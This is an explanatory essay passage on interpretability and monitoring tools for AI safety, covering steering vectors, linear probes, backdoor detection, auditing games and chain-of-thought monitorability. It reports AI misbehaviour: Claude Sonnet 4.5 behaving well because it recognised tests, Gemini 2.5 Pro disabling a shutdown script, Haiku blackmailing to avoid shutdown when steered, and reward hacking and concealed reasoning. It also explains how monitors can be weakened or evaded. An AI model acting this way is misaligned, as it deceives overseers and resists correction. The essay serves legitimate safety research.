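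Lindsey and colleagues' work on languages shows how much estimates of shared circuitry can depend on a threshold. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the parts of the graphs they considered multilingual, 20 of the 27 features were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The languages therefore appear to share about three quarters of this circuit if we count active features, but little more than a third if we compare the pruned graphs.

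## What internal readings are good for, and when they mislead

The engineer who paused the reporting job fixed the slow requests without understanding most of the software. A partial reading of a neural network could be just as useful if it settled a practical question, such as whether a model is cheating on a task or has detected that it is being tested. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned to such questions.

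### DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its team had hoped to reverse engineer neural networks completely, but that progress, both the team's and other people's, had been disappointing. SAEs still left out a significant part of the activations, with no sign that the gap would close. Models partly compensate when a researcher removes something, which makes the results of ablations harder to interpret. Most existing methods also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which comes from large models that write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns. Newer models had also begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested.

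The team now starts from a distant goal, such as preventing future models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models and score objectively. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. By that standard, the team thinks it wasted much of 2024 comparing SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful, so the team couldn't tell how much reducing it mattered.

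Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the usual recipe, if h₁ is the activation on a prompt that suggests a test and h₂ the activation on a matching prompt that doesn't, the vector is

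v = h₁ − h₂

and the researchers subtract some multiple of v from the model's activations as it runs. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Vectors taken from SAEs did no better, despite the years of work behind them.

The 8% may partly reflect a side effect of the intervention, because adding any large vector can disturb a model. The DeepMind team calls this the core difficulty of such experiments. It also mentions that several other vectors stopped Sonnet from ever saying it might be in a test, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the test scenario. The model may still have recognised the test without saying so, or those vectors may have changed something else. Counting its remarks about tests could not distinguish these two possibilities.

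Sometimes researchers don't look inside the model at all. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model always complied. Engineers often debug ordinary software the same way, by finding a likely cause in a log and then changing something to test it.

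### The case for still aiming at full explanation

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the most important discoveries rarely have an application anyone could name in advance. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had only considered plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The Sonnet experiment somewhat supports the first reader. Lindsey's team began it with no set score to improve, because they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way.

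*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that methods using a model's internals have to compete on the same tasks with simple methods that need fewer resources. Research then survives if it beats the simple method, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The critique argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving task scores.

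A score can measure understanding, though, if the task follows from an explanation. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at reconsidering too. They suspected that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which it would not have done if the explanation were badly wrong.

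This answers the critique only for explanations that someone already knows how to turn into a task. A researcher who discovers something basic about networks may not have such a task for years.

People also disagree about whether a full explanation is still achievable. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Cammarata has become more hopeful, because he thinks researchers can study a network's own neurons directly and use AI agents to test very large numbers of explanations. The DeepMind team isn't asking anyone to stop pursuing complete reverse engineering, but it regards this as one bet among several and wants people to judge it by results on tasks, like the others.

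Anthropic's interpretability team, long associated with the ambitious programme, has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability among six orientations in the field, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough for failures that behavioural tests miss.

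### What a linear probe measures

The simplest internal instrument is the linear probe. It calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is an activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers record activations on examples that they have labelled, say, "honest" and "dishonest". They adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The model itself doesn't change.

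Suppose the activation vector is x = (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and a made-up probe has w = (1, 0.5, −2, 0.5) and b = −1. Multiplying x and w entry by entry gives 2, −0.5, −1 and 1.5, which sum to 2. Adding b gives 1, so p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the last entry of x were 5 instead of 3, the total after adding b would be 2 and p would be about 0.88. The user then chooses a threshold for p above which the probe raises an alarm.

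A probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model computes x anyway, so it is practical to check every response of a busy system. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time.

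The word "know" in that title is stronger than a probe can justify, because probes detect correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the field's difficulties, along with the need for carefully chosen data. Suppose that in every training example of reward hacking, the model edited the files that check its work, and that in every honest example it left them alone. A probe could learn to recognise the editing rather than the cheating, much as the valve light at Three Mile Island tracked the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The probe would score perfectly on further examples of the same kind, but it would miss a model that cheated by looking up the answers and raise a false alarm whenever an honest model repaired a faulty test.

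A probe's accuracy on data unlike its training set matters more than its accuracy on a random sample held back from that set. A researcher can measure this by leaving one whole kind of cheating out of the training data and testing on it. DeepMind's SAE-based detectors did worse than ordinary probes on a test of this kind. The team also notes that a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark that is too easy and still miss strategic deception.

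### Rare behaviour and false alarms

As with the descriptions of rarely active neurons, even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one case in 10,000 is bad. Among a million cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99 | 1 | 100 |
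| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if s is the share of bad cases that the probe catches, f the share of harmless cases that it flags, and r the share of all cases that are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of bad and harmless examples. In such a test, r is 0.5 and 99% of this probe's alarms would be real, though the probe itself is unchanged. A user who sees only that result could expect nearly every alarm to be worth acting on. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, because a "detector" that never raises an alarm would classify 99.99% of the million cases correctly, while the probe classifies 99% correctly.

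For half of the alarms to be real, the probe would have to flag only about one harmless case in 10,000. The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case. If the probe checks every token, wrongly flags 1% of them and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag almost every harmless response of 1,000 tokens. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so it would flag fewer harmless responses than that, but someone still has to set the threshold for whole responses.

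The probe in the table is still useful. It narrows a million cases to about 10,000 and keeps all but one of the bad ones, which makes it practical to run a second check that takes more time and resources. If the second check has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, it flags 98 bad cases and 100 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms are real. This calculation depends on independence, and two probes trained on the same examples have probably learned some of the same accidental patterns. A person who reads the flagged conversation is therefore a better second check than another probe.

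### Signals that don't drive the output

A reading can be accurate and still have no bearing on what the model does next. Anthropic gives an example in its preliminary results of May 2026. When a model is asked for the colour of grass in one word, several of its features for green are active. Two look almost the same by the usual measures, since similar passages activate them and both make words for green more likely. Yet inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

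The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. The feature that had shown no effect connects to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as web pages do. Inhibiting it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The label "green" was right for both features but too coarse to predict when either would affect the answer.

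To see how often this happens, the researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right one first, and guessing would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing, when it saw only the passages that activate each feature. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its later connections improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that people who label a feature from the passages that activate it should be wary of treating the label as an explanation.

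The same problem affects audits. The researchers found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Haiku generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the features led it to blackmail, but strengthening the others, which seemed to concern talking about desperation, had no effect. An auditor who monitored the latter features would get false alarms from novels and news reports that discuss desperation.

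A direction that helps detect a behaviour may not help change it. In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 open models with up to 8 billion weights. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used simple probes to catch models with backdoors, so Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions used in that work and steered along it. It worked no better than random directions. Without that comparison, any change in behaviour might have looked like success. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor would not know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

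*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compares methods for getting two Gemma models to discuss a topic and for detecting the topic in a passage. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks.

### Finding a planted behaviour

Auditing games test whether internal tools help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover it. Anyone can score the result because the correct answer is known. The DeepMind team cites a game of this kind as a task directly about understanding a model.

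A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The first takes an activation and generates a description of it. The second is used to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. The description is already text, so it doesn't need labelling afterwards as SAE features do.

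On an automated benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool did better than those using the baseline methods. They could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. The tool also helped in a real audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. Its descriptions showed cases where the model believed that someone was evaluating it but did not say so.

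Nothing in the training rewards a description for being true. In principle, the two copies could consistently use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning without making the reconstruction worse. They begin as language models, which presumably keeps their text close to normal usage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. To guard against such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings in their case studies by other means, including changes to the prompt. A description can still provide a valuable lead, even if an investigator has to confirm it elsewhere.

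Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant them through brief training on narrow material, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training, alongside everything else the model learns, might leave no such trace. Success in an auditing game is therefore good evidence that a tool can find something, but weaker evidence about how much it would miss in a model with no planted behaviours.

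### Neurons as instruments

Most of these tools need training or labelled examples of their own. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examine how much an investigator can do with the neurons a model already has. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the J-lens associates with their outputs.

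The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result for a method that needs no labels. A probe is probably the better choice when good examples of the behaviour are available, but neurons are a place to start when there is only a description of it, perhaps because nobody has yet caught a model doing it.

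Neurons did relatively better at steering. Adding a neuron's output vector, w_out, to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This makes sense, since the network already adds w_out when the neuron is active, while a probe's w is only the vector that best separated two sets of examples.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models, which have had extra training, with those of the models they came from. The original model gives an investigator a normal value to compare a reading with, which is usually missing inside a network. The test cases included backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.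 In these models, finetuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in the original training. The comparison helped auditors find hidden behaviours, and some of the auditing methods worked from the weights.

Their other case study concerns unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. The usual evidence of success is a low score on a test of that knowledge, here the cybersecurity part of a benchmark called WMDP. A low score could mean that the facts are gone or that something now stops the model from using them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who looked only at test scores could release such a model believing the knowledge was gone. Kroll's argument that a system's outcomes can stand in for its mechanism is weakest in cases like this,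 where two models give the same wrong answers but carry different risks.

### Written reasoning as a log

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it much as engineers read a log. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that monitors given a model's reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors given only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically more informative.

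A model learns to write a chain of thought because doing so leads to better answers, whereas a programmer writes a log line to record a particular event. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text is part of the computation. That is a reason to expect it to contain real intermediate steps, but it may leave some out, and a step may not have done what the text claims. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which it had not used.

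*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, describes monitoring a model's chain of thought as promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

One threat is that models could learn to control what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task included an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often remarked in their reasoning that they were failing. Larger models complied somewhat more often. In one small model, the compliance rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the stage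 of training that rewards good answers. The researchers acknowledge that following such instructions is only a stand-in for concealing a plan, and they did not know why compliance was so low or whether it would stay low.

By November, the outlook for monitoring models' written reasoning had worsened. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, because a model that does this well can leave more out of its written reasoning. They also measured how well models control their reasoning when asked. Models that had become better at predicting text in their first stage of training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written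 by other models could increase control. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The two OpenAI studies differ on reinforcement learning, which reduced control in the small model in the March study but could increase it in the November study. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the training rewards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found a similar dependence in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Other researchers had reported that the early stages of such training make reasoning more informative without extra effort. Xiong and colleagues found that this happens only with some training data, and that the diversity of the data is critical.

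In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Constantin noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper. Lindsey says OpenAI itself has reported that Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and gives this trend as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations. Visible reasoning is losing detail for the same reason that models are improving, so developers can't restore that detail simply by asking for it.

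### When a reading becomes a training target

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does. In an invented example, a model takes a shortcut on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning 80 times. To reduce shortcuts, the developer penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions one. Afterwards, the model takes 90 shortcuts and mentions 20 of them.

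Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would see a 75% fall and think the penalty was working, but shortcuts actually fell by only 10%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from fewer of the shortcuts taken appearing in the reasoning. Before the training, about 2% of the tasks with no mention of a shortcut involved one. Afterwards about 7% do, so the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. The developer could discover this only with another way of detecting shortcuts. OpenAI lists direct training pressure on the reasoning among the ways that monitoring could get worse, and has committed to not applying such pressure to its frontier models.

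Rewarding a model's written reasoning isn't always harmful. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a way to tell in advance, by comparing what that reward encourages with what the reward for the final output encourages. In one experiment, a model tracks a series of coin flips and reports the final state. Recording each flip correctly leads to the right answer, so rewarding it reinforces reasoning that is both useful and informative. The danger comes when the two rewards conflict, as they would if a shortcut still earned a reward for the output but mentioning it in the reasoning was penalized. The framework's predictions matched the results in the coin task and in another about inserting backdoors into code.

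Probes can have the same problem. If a developer trained a model to keep a probe's reading low, the model might stop behaving badly, or it might continue behaving badly with different activations. The reading would fall in both cases, so it would lose much of its value as evidence. A developer who wants to use a reading in training therefore needs a second measurement that plays no part in the training.

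### Which conditions networks meet

Networks meet some of the conditions for useful instrumentation better than ordinary software does, and others hardly at all:

| Condition | How networks compare |
|---|---|
| A question that a reading could settle | Available for specific questions, such as whether a model has recognised a test |
| A check on what the reading stands for | Possible through interventions, but much harder for unfamiliar inputs |
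| A normal value to compare it with | Available for a finetuned model, from its original version; otherwise mostly missing |
| Readings that separate rival explanations | Sometimes; two features with the same label can have different effects |
| Readings linked to a single event | Easy for one token, harder over a long task |
| Measured cases that include the important ones | Often missing, because the behaviour is rare or nobody has seen it yet |
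| Measurement that leaves the behaviour alone | True while nobody trains on the reading |
| A suspected cause that someone can change | Easy for an activation, unreliable for a concept |

The weak rows matter more when an instrument raises no alarm than when it raises one. An investigator can follow up an alarm by reading the conversation, rerunning it with one value changed and comparing the result with that of a random change of the same size. The absence of an alarm leaves nothing to follow up, and it is reassuring only to the extent that researchers have shown that the instrument catches similar cases. They cannot show this for behaviour that no model has yet displayed, because they have no cases to test.
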